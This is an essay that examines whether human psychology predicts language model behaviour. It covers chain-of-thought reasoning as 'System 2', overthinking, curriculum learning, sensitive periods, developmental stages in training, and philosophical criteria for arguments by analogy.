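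A language model can answer at once or write out intermediate reasoning first, called a chain of thought. Researchers often treat the immediate answer as System 1 and the chain of thought as System 2. If this comparison holds, written reasoning should correct hasty mistakes, but it might also make a good first answer worse.

### One system or two?

People who give the supposedly deliberate answer to such problems tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. Time pressure or a second task often makes these answers rarer. But in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) notes that later experiments have often found small effects or none. In one meta-analysis, limiting deliberation increased cooperative choices by only 3.1% on average. De Neys concludes that we have no solid grounds for assuming that intuition cannot produce certain answers.

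Others doubt that there are two systems. Osman argued that a single system whose properties vary by degree would explain the evidence equally well. Evans and Stanovich (2013) replied in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that critics were attacking a generic theory that nobody holds. They defended a version in which fast processes supply a default answer, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. *Only One?* (2013) objected that this version looks much like a single-process theory.

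A language model is closer to the single-process view, because the same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people also use one network, which produces short chains of thought when they respond quickly and long ones when they deliberate.

### Trick questions and letter counting

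*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested people and a version of GPT-3 on 150 new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People got 38% right, and GPT-3 got 5%. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning and gave the tempting answer 29% of the time. It still got only 28% right because it often made other mistakes. The instruction also told the model which method to use, so the improvement was not due to extra reasoning alone.

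GPT-4 got 96% right, usually after writing out its reasoning. When told to give only a short answer, it still got 88% right. So a model can learn to immediately give answers that psychologists had attributed to System 2. This agrees with De Neys's argument about people.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) checked the mapping between reasoning settings and Kahneman's two systems with letter counting, which Kahneman used as an example of a System 2 task. Six models counted letters in "raspberry" and in invented words such as "waspbewwy", with reasoning either off or set to high. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it on. When GPT-5.4 counted the w's in "waspbewwy", turning reasoning on raised its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

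The two Claude models scored 100% in both settings. With reasoning off, they usually still reasoned by spelling the word out in the visible answer. This is a problem for any experiment that uses the setting to switch System 2 on and off. Reasoning also doesn't always help with character-level tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), it lowered one Qwen model's accuracy on some of them and made almost no difference to a Gemma model that was already close to perfect.

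### Defaults and customer ratings

The main experiment by Halimeh and colleagues tested a less obvious prediction. They had 3,600 agents, based on the same six models, shop in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. In one condition, the store had already selected one of the two. People are thought to accept such defaults automatically, so reasoning should weaken the effect. In another condition, one product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Such labels are thought to work through reflection, so reasoning should strengthen their effect.

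Both predictions were correct on average. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time, by design. With reasoning on, the share of agents that kept the default fell from 92% to 86%, and the share that followed the customer ratings rose from 96% to 98%.

However, no single model clearly showed both effects. Reasoning weakened the effect of the default in GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models, most in Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the share fell from 84% to 48%. It strengthened the effect of ratings in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In GPT-5.4 it slightly weakened the effect of ratings, though nearly every choice followed the ratings in both settings.

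Reasoning may simply help the shopper use relevant information better, which would produce both effects whether or not there are two systems. Customer satisfaction is a good reason to choose a product, while a box the store has already ticked is not. A better test would include a social cue that carries no information about quality, such as the choice of shoppers whose names begin with M, and a default that does, such as one based on the customer's own past orders. If the dual-process account is right, reasoning should still strengthen the effect of the social cue and weaken that of the default.

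The human evidence for the prediction is also weak. In the human experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted, people's inclination to think hard made only a small and inconsistent difference to how the nudges affected them.

Reasoning also leaves some biases largely unchanged. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judged sources of information with reasoning on and off. In both settings, sources with specious numbers influenced the models about as much as sources with plausible methods.

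### Two analogies at once

In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same problems. Each problem combined two analogies, such as "library is to book as stable is to horse" and "story is to building as layer is to cake". The researchers shuffled the second words of the pairs, so participants had to work out which words belonged together. This example is hard because "library" also goes naturally with "building", and "story" with "book".

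The 26 people were slower and less accurate when the wrong pairs were more similar in meaning than the right ones. Some of them could press keys to color the words according to either reading, and they did so more often on these harder problems. The best models, all from the Llama family, also did worse on the harder problems.

The theory suggests that considering one reading at a time should help. People who spent more time looking at the correct coloring did better, although they may have looked at it longer because they already had the answer. The same problems were hard for people and models, but early tests of step-by-step prompts on models were inconclusive, and asking models to write out each possible reading made them less accurate.

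### When longer reasoning hurts

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asked models 100 questions meant to be easy for people, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 percentage points overall. But it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude's by 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a phrase. Each category had only five questions, so each question was worth 20 points. Tang suggests that reasoning led the models away from correct initial answers, but did not test whether those initial answers were correct.

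Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did look at earlier answers. They cut off a model's reasoning after each line and made it answer immediately. They call overthinking harmful if the model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. The results for the language model Qwen3 were:

| Test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first right answer |
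|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

Reasoning helped a lot overall, even though many chains of thought reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. The last column overstates what better stopping could achieve, because it requires the answer key and gives credit for lucky guesses. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. Successive answers from one chain of thought are not independent, so luck matters less than this. In separate tests on questions with images, harmful overthinking was more common without a list of options (24% against 11%), which lucky guesses would not explain.

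Caldarella and colleagues tested a practical rule that stopped image-reading models from reasoning further once their answer had stayed the same for five lines. The rule cut the length of the reasoning by about half, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also classified 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking in such models. Most involved faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and calculation mistakes were never the most common kind.

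*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models were more likely to fail questions about what other people believe or intend when their reasoning was longer. Difficulty may explain some of this, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. But limiting the length reduced the problem, so length was probably part of the cause.

Agents that can use tools can also fail by reasoning when they should use a tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives an example in which a model with reasoning on did a calculation itself and got it wrong, while the same model with reasoning off ran a program. In another, the model with reasoning on concluded that a document was inaccessible without trying to open it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes agents that make more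 and more complicated plans but never carry them out. Some researchers call this "analysis paralysis", a human term that fits the behavior but doesn't explain it.

### Disrupted intuition, accumulated errors or limited attention

Tang's explanation comes from human psychology: deliberation disrupts a good intuition. A simpler possibility is that each step of reasoning carries some risk of error. If the risk is 3.5% per step, the chance of getting every step right is 0.965ⁿ after n steps, or 70% after 10 steps and 34% after 30. Reasoning then helps only if its benefit outweighs this risk.

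Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the risk also grows along the way, because a model's attention is spread over more and more text. In their formula, the error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + cd

where ε₀ is the error at the start and c is its growth per step. The chance that all m steps are right is then at most

exp(−mε₀ − cm(m + 1)/2)

They tested models on puzzles that require swapping neighboring items until a list reaches a target order. For GPT-4o, they estimated ε₀ at 0.02 and c at 0.001:

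| Swaps needed | Constant risk of 3.5% | Growing risk | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 17% | 10% | below 10% beyond 50 |

The growing risk fits the results better than a constant risk, which is expected because the researchers chose its values to fit them. A statistical test also favored the growing risk. But this does not show that attention is the cause. The measured spread of attention accounted for only about 11% of the growth in errors required by the formula.

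Guo and colleagues also compared their account, that attention is the limit, with the idea that models could solve the puzzles but choose the wrong length of reasoning. They argued that if length were the problem, training a model on solutions of the ideal length should raise accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, and encouraging longer reasoning should raise it by more than 10. If attention were the limit, the gains should be below 3 and 2 points, respectively. The actual gains were 0.9 and about 0.8 points.

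This is less decisive than it looks, because Guo and colleagues set the thresholds for the rival account themselves, and the training result comes from one model with 8 billion weights. Telling the models the correct number of swaps raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, which meets the 5-point threshold Guo and colleagues had set for training. Giving the models a program that solves the puzzles helped much more. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, accuracy was 76% to 94% with the program and 17% to 42% with reasoning alone.

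The experiment can't show whether reasoning disrupts intuition, because every condition without the program used written reasoning, and nobody would expect good intuition about a 30-swap puzzle. Tang's questions need few steps, so accumulated errors are a less plausible explanation for the results on them.

To separate the three explanations, one could take questions that a model answers correctly when it responds immediately, and insert different kinds of text before its answer. If the problem is accumulated errors, reasoning with no mistakes should not lower accuracy. If the problem is attention, irrelevant text of the same length should lower accuracy as much as reasoning does. If deliberation disrupts intuition, even correct reasoning should lower accuracy, and by more than irrelevant text does.

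### Turning slow reasoning into fast answers

Practice can make a slow skill automatic. A child who once counted on her fingers to add 7 and 5 eventually just knows that the answer is 12. Leibo and colleagues argue that even complicated sequences of reasoning can become habits of thought in this way. Developers can try something similar by training a model on the answers it reached through reasoning, with the reasoning removed.

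Yu and others (2024) at Meta had a model answer questions using several slow methods, kept the answers it gave consistently, and fine-tuned it to give them directly. The model kept much of the benefit of some methods, such as rephrasing a question before answering it, but the training failed for chains of thought on mathematical word problems.

Removing the steps gradually can work better. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a small model, GPT-2, to multiply with written steps, then deleted more of them as training went on. The final model could multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training without steps failed beyond four digits. This resembles a person who skips more steps with practice, but the analogy isn't needed to explain the result, since each stage requires only a small change to what the weights already do.

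Models also have a limit with no clear human counterpart. A model has a fixed number of layers to compute the first token of its answer, but each token of reasoning it writes beforehand gives it another pass through those layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, no amount of training will let the model complete it in an immediate answer.

Results from newer models suggest that some skills depend on written reasoning more than others. Caldarella and colleagues forced R1-VL, a model trained to reason about images, to answer at once. Its accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 79.6% on science diagrams, but from 52.8% to 26.2% on mathematical problems with figures. Developers can also train a model to decide when to reason. One such model, DualMind-VLM, was about as accurate as a model trained to reason at length (66.3% compared with 66.6%) and used less than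 half as much reasoning.

Practice can make it harder for people to adapt when a rule changes, and developers might look for the same effect in models. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) trained people to search for certain letters until it became almost effortless. When those letters became the ones to ignore, people found the task very hard and took a long time to adjust. A model that reasons in writing can often follow a changed rule as soon as it reads about it. If training a model to skip that reasoning works like human practice, the resulting model should be worse at following the changed rule, even if both models were equally accurate under the old one.

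### Does the theory add any predictions?

Much of the evidence fits the simpler rule that extra computation helps when its intermediate steps are reliable. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) develops a version of this idea and cites a finding by Sprague and others that chains of thought help mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks. The rule also covers letter counting and long puzzles, where dual-process theory adds little.

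Psychology is more useful for finding tasks on which reasoning will hurt. Liu and others (2025) chose six tasks on which deliberation or verbal thinking makes people do worse. For example, people who describe a face in words can become worse at recognizing it. They expected reasoning to hurt models on three of the tasks, where they thought people and models shared the relevant limits: recognizing faces, learning an artificial grammar from examples, and learning categories that have exceptions. Reasoning lowered accuracy on all three. On the other three, where they thought the human limits did not apply to models, reasoning made no difference or helped.

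The plain rule can explain these failures afterwards, on the grounds that the steps were unreliable, but it would not have identified the tasks in advance. Predictions based only on the human findings would have been right for only half of the tasks, so someone also had to judge which human limits models share. A psychologist who believes people have one system of thinking, not two, could have made the same prediction from the same experiments.

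## Child development: stages, simple beginnings and sensitive periods

Most of the comparisons so far have been with adults. Children are a closer match for a model in pretraining in one respect, since both start without knowing any words and learn a language mainly from examples. Researchers have drawn three predictions about language models from how children learn. Learning should go better when easy material comes first. A language should be easiest to learn early. Skills should appear in a fixed order, with temporary setbacks, as when a child who has been saying "went" begins to say "goed".

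### Easy material first

The idea of beginning with easy material comes as much from research on networks as from research on children. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, some with nested clauses. The network failed when it trained on all the sentences from the start, but succeeded when it trained on the simple ones first. It also succeeded with all the sentences when its memory was short at first and Elman gradually lengthened it. Elman called this "starting small" and suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way. In 1999, however, Rohde and Plaut reported that similar networks learned at least as well from the full set of sentences.

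The speech children hear may not be very well ordered either. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, notes that parents do not typically tune their speech to a child's level of development, so the human finding behind this expectation is weak.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, has prompted many attempts to apply the idea. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a person needs to become fluent, or on at most 10 million. One aim is to find out what makes people such efficient learners, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) lists ways teams have sorted their texts, including by sentence length, complexity, variety of vocabulary and the presumed difficulty of the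 source.

Easy-to-hard ordering has produced disappointing results. Curriculum learning (training in a planned order) was again the most popular approach in the third edition, which received 32 models. But Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that changes to the architecture or the training objective worked best. One winning model learned by filling in hidden words, and its training concentrated on the words that were hardest for it to predict. Models in the competition have learned a good deal of grammar from as many words as a person hears, though Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that they don't yet learn it in a humanlike way.

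The fourth edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), has a more encouraging entry. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes two models that trained first on single utterances and then on whole documents. They ranked 6th and 7th of 55 when the paper was written. Compared with a model trained without this curriculum, the better one scored 8.5 points higher on a supplementary grammar test and slightly lower on the main one. The model trained without the curriculum also differed in size and shape, so the training order may not explain the gain.

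A competition cannot settle the question, because the teams' models differ in many ways at once. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) ran a better test in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, with the same texts either in random order or sorted by one of three measures: the age at which people usually learn a text's words, how common the words are, or how varied its verbs are.

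Sorting by age made no consistent difference to grammar. Sorting by verbs improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the largest of these models. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. The sorted orders seemed to make the smallest models more stable late in training, but this benefit had mostly disappeared in models with 410 million weights, still tiny by current standards.

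The sorted texts also began with material unlike the language young children hear. The texts with low scores, which came first, included a lot of computer code, because code is repetitive and therefore fairly easy for a model to predict. Sorting also changed which sources the model saw at each stage, so Elgaar and Amiri could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

The best evidence for easy-to-hard training comes from *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025). The paper took the texts that a model had seen up to its best point in sorted training, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. The sorted model still did better, so the benefit did not come only from leaving out the hardest texts. But the comparison favored the sorted model, because both models stopped at the point where the sorted one scored highest. The paper also chose three cases in which performance later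 fell.

The order of training texts clearly can matter, since sorting them is a form of blocked practice and can make a network forget what came first. Some developers do plan the order of pretraining, but for a reason that has little to do with starting small. Elgaar and Amiri describe how the OLMo 2 models finish with a short stage that contains more high-quality text. The best text comes last because it has more influence on the finished model at that point.

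### A second language late in training

The evidence on early language learning in people is much firmer. People who begin a second language after early childhood tend to end up less proficient than those who begin sooner, particularly in accent and grammar. Children who move abroad can lose their first language entirely, as the Korean adoptees in the earlier relapse experiments did, but adults rarely do. Researchers call this early period of life a sensitive or critical period. They disagree about its cause, and some of the difference between children and adults may be social, because adults are less likely to be immersed in the new language.

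One theory of sensitive periods is that the brain becomes less able to change as it matures. Another is that learning itself causes them, because as a network gets better at its first language, its weights settle into values that are hard to shift. If that were true of every successful learner, a language model should have a sensitive period too.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the timing of exposure to a language affects how well models learn it. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models were trained on both languages from the start, while others went through the German or Finnish text six times before any English. Both groups got the same amount of training in each language,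 so only the timing differed.

The late learners did as well in English as the models that had learned both languages together, or slightly better. When English came first instead, the models forgot nearly all of it once training switched to the second language. Both results are the opposite of what happens in people. Training eight times as long on each language did not produce a sensitive period either.

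Part of the late learners' success may come from recency, because they finished training on English alone while the others were still training on two languages. The GPT-2 results fit this explanation, since continuing the first language alongside English made the model's English worse. In RoBERTa, however, continuing the first language helped.

To make the models behave more like people, Constantinescu and colleagues had to add a penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, when the second language began. In simplified form, training then minimizes

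error on the second language + λ · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of a weight at the end of the first language, Fᵢ measures how important that weight was for the first language, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving an important weight is expensive, so the model has to learn the second language mostly with the others. With a moderate λ, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well. Keeping the first language fully intact raised the error on the second by about 1.5, which means giving the right token about 4.5 times less probability.

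The researchers built in both halves of the human pattern, because a rule that protects the weights used for one language will preserve that language and interfere with learning the next. The result with the penalty therefore does not show that the penalty resembles anything in the brain. The result without the penalty is more informative because it refutes the claim that a sensitive period follows from successful learning alone. It is also consistent with the theory of a maturing brain, though the researchers do not consider it strong evidence for that theory. Some much smaller networks in earlier research did become resistant to new learning, perhaps because they had little spare capacity.

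The choice of first language made surprisingly little difference. In a further experiment with eleven first languages, models that started with a language related to English were slightly better at predicting English text, but not reliably better at English grammar. Training first on Java, a programming language, helped with English grammar more than most of the human languages did. A small follow-up, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026), examined the internal representations of a two-layer model that learned German or Finnish after English. The two languages differed more in the second layer than in the first, but the experiment did not test how well the model had learned either.

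Models may still be more receptive at some points in training than at others. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that models memorize text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. Before that, they have more unused capacity but may not yet have learned enough about language to store a passage word for word. Agents trained by reward can also learn worse after too much early practice. Neither effect is a reason to expect models to learn a language badly if it is introduced late.

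### The same stages in every model

The third expectation, a fixed order of skills, looks at first like a success, since models rely on word frequency early in training and on longer and longer stretches of text later. Researchers measure this with n-grams, which are runs of n words. The two-word version estimates the probability of "sugar" after "and" by counting:

P(sugar | and) = count of "and sugar" / count of "and"

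In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared such counts with the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and used three architectures, two of which do not have ordinary attention layers. In all of them, the predictions came to resemble the statistics for one word, then two, then three and so on. At each stage, the predictions moved away from the simpler statistics, and those of larger models moved further.

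Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. This is a statistical match and doesn't show how the models compute their predictions. The remaining 2% could include much of what people find interesting about a model, such as getting a rare fact right.

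Even a consistent order of stages is weak evidence that models develop like children. A language with 50,000 words has 50,000 word frequencies to learn, but 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. Any learner sees each word far more often than any particular triple, so it will learn the word frequencies first.

Networks that have nothing to do with language also learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so learning in this order does not by itself make a model childlike. Biderman and colleagues describe OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and seems to learn the dimensions of space one after another. The stages also don't depend much on the order of the training texts. Elgaar and Amiri found that their smallest models passed through the same phases whether the texts were sorted or shuffled, although the researchers had fitted a single set of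 five phases to all the runs, which makes agreement more likely.

Children and models also learn different things at each stage. A model first learns that words like "the" are common, but few children start with "the". Frank notes that frequency explains only a modest part of why some words are harder for children than others, because a word's concreteness, sound and use in sentences also matter.

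Comparing the pace of learning is more informative than comparing the order. Frank analyzed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a given word are

odds = C · (age)^κ

where C depends on the child and the word. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 20 months. With a κ of 10.6, the chance is 43% at 24 months, but with a κ of 1 it is only 12%. Children therefore get much more out of each additional hour as they grow older.

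Language models did not speed up in this way. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and their values of κ clustered around 1. The kind of text doesn't seem to explain this, since *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or German.

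Children may speed up because their memory and attention mature, or because the words they know help them work out new ones. Part of the increase may only reflect better pronunciation, since parents reported what their children said, not what they understood. But the gap between 1 and 10 is large, and the fixed order of stages would not have revealed it.

### Copying before suppression

Setbacks seem more distinctive than stages, because a learner has no obvious reason to get worse with practice. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied one setback in detail in *Copying Before Suppression*. They gave models unfinished sentences that name one person twice and another once. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". They compared the probabilities of the two names at many points in training.

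The models began at about 50%, as expected from guessing. Accuracy then fell, to 31.7% in a model with 160 million weights, before rising to nearly 100%. The same model's predictions of ordinary text improved throughout, so the average error did not reveal the dip. The dip also appeared in all nine other training runs that the researchers checked, which used different random starts or orders of text.

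Two processes that developed at different times caused the dip. Some attention heads learned early to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, and they favored the name that appeared twice. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with their average output on sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference moved toward the right answer. When they changed only the name the heads read, the heads promoted the new name instead, which is good evidence that they were copying.

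Another head later learned to lower the probability of the repeated name. At the model's worst point, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand training steps later, it gave 85%. When the researchers put the head's weights from the fully trained model into the early one, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. In models of three sizes, this change alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought.

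Similar reversals occurred in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, but the researchers did not establish that the same mechanism was responsible. They also don't know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only once the model has learned to copy, or the order may depend on the training text.

### Is this like "goed"?

Children learning English often say "came" at first, then sometimes say "comed", and finally return to "came". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning. The usual explanation is that the child has learned the rule of adding "-ed" and applies it too widely. The dip in accuracy is smaller than the textbook account suggests. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) cites research that puts such errors below 10% even at their peak. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), children switch back and forth between the correct and incorrect forms of many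 verbs, so there is no single period in which all verbs get worse.

Networks have reproduced this curve before, but the resemblance can be misleading. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a simple network on the past tense, and *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* reports that its errors broadly followed the U-shape found in children. But they had trained it first on ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then suddenly added 410 more, mostly regular. Critics pointed out that this change in the training data could explain the dip, and that children hear no such sudden change. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) notes that networks of that period also made different kinds of mistakes from children. Children rarely treat a regular verb as irregular, for instance by saying "pang" for "pinged".

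In both the dip that Dahiya and Blondin found and a child's "goed", a broadly useful habit develops before whatever keeps it in check. But the child already knew "went" and temporarily stops using it, whereas the model had only been guessing. The model also mistakenly repeated a name it had just read, while the child builds a form that adults don't use. And the model was wrong roughly two-thirds of the time, far more often than children are.

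How children recover from these errors is still uncertain, so it is unclear whether the causes match those in the model. If children stop saying "goed" because their memory of "went" becomes stronger, nothing in the model corresponds to this. *A Theory of Language Learning* proposes that a child who expects "goed" and hears "went" learns a negative rule against "goed", which would be closer to the model's suppressing head. But researchers can only infer the child's mechanism from what the child says, because they cannot test it by altering the child's brain.

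A fairer comparison would use the same task. One could track the probabilities of "went" and "goed" over a model's training, and look for heads that promote the regular ending before others suppress it. The BabyLM results include a related test, which compares models' preferences for the past tenses of invented verbs with people's. The models made no progress over the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve. But invented verbs have no correct irregular form, so the test can't show whether models, like children, start producing "goed" after having used "went" correctly.

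### Why study a model's development?

Even if children are a poor guide to what happens in training, developmental research offers a useful method, which is to study how a behavior arises. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers too often study only the finished model and patch whatever they don't like, instead of asking why training produced a behavior. They measure progress by how well developers can predict what a training run will produce, change its course while it is under way, and design training that reliably gives the desired result. So far, developers' predictions are good mainly for the average prediction error.

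Studying only the finished model can also be misleading. Some networks contain neurons that respond to only one category of input, and studying these once seemed like a good way to understand how a network works. Later research found that they were left over from early training and made the network perform worse. Dahiya and Blondin's copying heads are a similar case, since someone who tested only the final model would have no reason to suspect that it had ever tended to predict the wrong name.

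Trott gives an example of how timing can help to identify a mechanism. He and a colleague studied how models learn that "lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a very small model, two attention heads began to attend to the word that indicates the meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly", at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. Disabling such heads made the model worse at distinguishing them, but had no effect early in training, before it had learned to do so. Larger models had more heads that could perform the same function, so disabling a few had less effect.

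Trott compares this with the way psychologists use milestones in infancy, but expects that a good theory of language models may look very different from a theory of human thought. Biderman and colleagues accept that developers who need to fix a harmful model today cannot wait for such a theory. They see immediate fixes and developmental research as complementary, and say the developmental approach has already been useful in studying memorization. In 2023, Biderman and others predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text that came later in training. They based this prediction on how training changes weights, not on how children learn. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction.

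## Standards for treating likeness to people as evidence

Anyone who uses human psychology to predict how a language model will learn has to decide how much evidence the model's likeness to people provides. Philosophers have worked on this problem for analogies in general, and psychiatrists for animals studied in place of patients.

### What philosophers ask of an analogy

An argument by analogy starts with two things that are alike in some known respects and concludes that they are also alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

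Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. For example, one could argue that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica but probably less suitable for life, so this extra likeness makes the conclusion less probable.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in tables that separate known likenesses, known differences and open questions. A table for extinction might look like this:

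| Rat that has lost its fear of a tone | Model fine-tuned to stop a behavior | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The fear fades when the shocks stop | The behavior fades as training makes it less probable | Known likeness |
| The rat can learn each time it hears the tone | The weights stay fixed while people use the model | Known difference |
| The fear returns in the original chamber | The behavior may return with an old kind of prompt | Open question |

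Hesse also required that, in the better-known case, the known likenesses be causally linked to the feature that the argument carries over. On Bouton's account, a rat's faded fear returns because the rat has formed a second memory that depends heavily on its surroundings. An engineer who expects a model's faded behavior to return needs some reason, beyond the fading itself, to think that fine-tuning also adds a response that depends on the prompt.

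Hesse's last requirement was that the known differences between the two cases must not include anything essential to the better-known one. Physicists once compared the flow of heat to the flow of a fluid, with great success. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

These requirements can be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as its color and its crooked path, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but the guess was well worth testing. Hesse also wanted likenesses that people can observe without a theory, which excludes things that are alike only in having equations of the same form, such as electric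 current in a wire and water in a pipe. DeltaNet and the Rescorla–Wagner rule also share an equation, and it gave unusually exact predictions.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, defends two broader conditions. First, in the better-known case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument carries over. Second, nothing known should prevent the same connection from holding in the other case.

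A geometrical example shows how this works. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but the connection that matters is the proof. If several positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. In a rectangle with sides x and y, the perimeter fixes x + y, and the area is xy. In a box with sides x, y and z, the surface area fixes xy + yz + zx, and the product of those three terms is

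(xy)(yz)(zx) = (xyz)²

This is the square of the volume, so the same proof works for boxes.

Bartha's conditions could have helped researchers decide where to use blocked practice with language models. Noh and colleagues attribute the human advantage of blocks to working memory, which holds related examples together. A model's context also holds examples together, but a weight update does not keep earlier examples available for comparison, so the connection fails in training. Spelling this out beforehand would have given researchers a reason to use blocks within the context but not in the order of training. However, it is easier to choose the right connection when the results are already known.

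John Norton rejects general rules for judging analogies. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each inference depends on a particular fact about both things, which researchers have to establish by investigation. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon that grew and joined the sunlit edge, as mountain peaks do on Earth at sunrise. He was justified in concluding that the moon has mountains because straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows there. He didn't need the comparison to Earth, and could have used a face turning toward a lantern, with the tip of the nose lighting up first. Resemblance alone could mislead, because parts of the moon look like seas but contain no water.

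Norton's approach also treats the limits of an analogy as something to measure. Engineers use friction in a moving fluid to estimate how fast the fluid loses heat, through the equation

f/8 = St

where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Experiments have shown that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but not for liquids or for smooth flow. In much the same way, the Rescorla–Wagner rule holds for a one-layer predictor but not for a network with many layers.

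Bartha objects that the fact Norton relies on is often what researchers are trying to find out. This is usually the case with language models. Engineers who already knew that a model and a person shared a mechanism would hardly need the analogy. Bartha's conditions are therefore more useful for deciding what to test, and Norton's approach for interpreting the results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned more bluntly in 2008 that, as MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* summarizes it, things that look alike on the surface may work quite differently, so understanding one usually doesn't help with the other unless they are alike at a deep level. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* objects that what counts as deep depends on the purpose. Comparing a hammer to a mask by color and texture is superficial for someone who has to carry them, but sensible for someone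 choosing a wall decoration. Similarly, a humanlike writing style helps a great deal in predicting a model's next message but very little in predicting whether its weights will keep a deleted fact.

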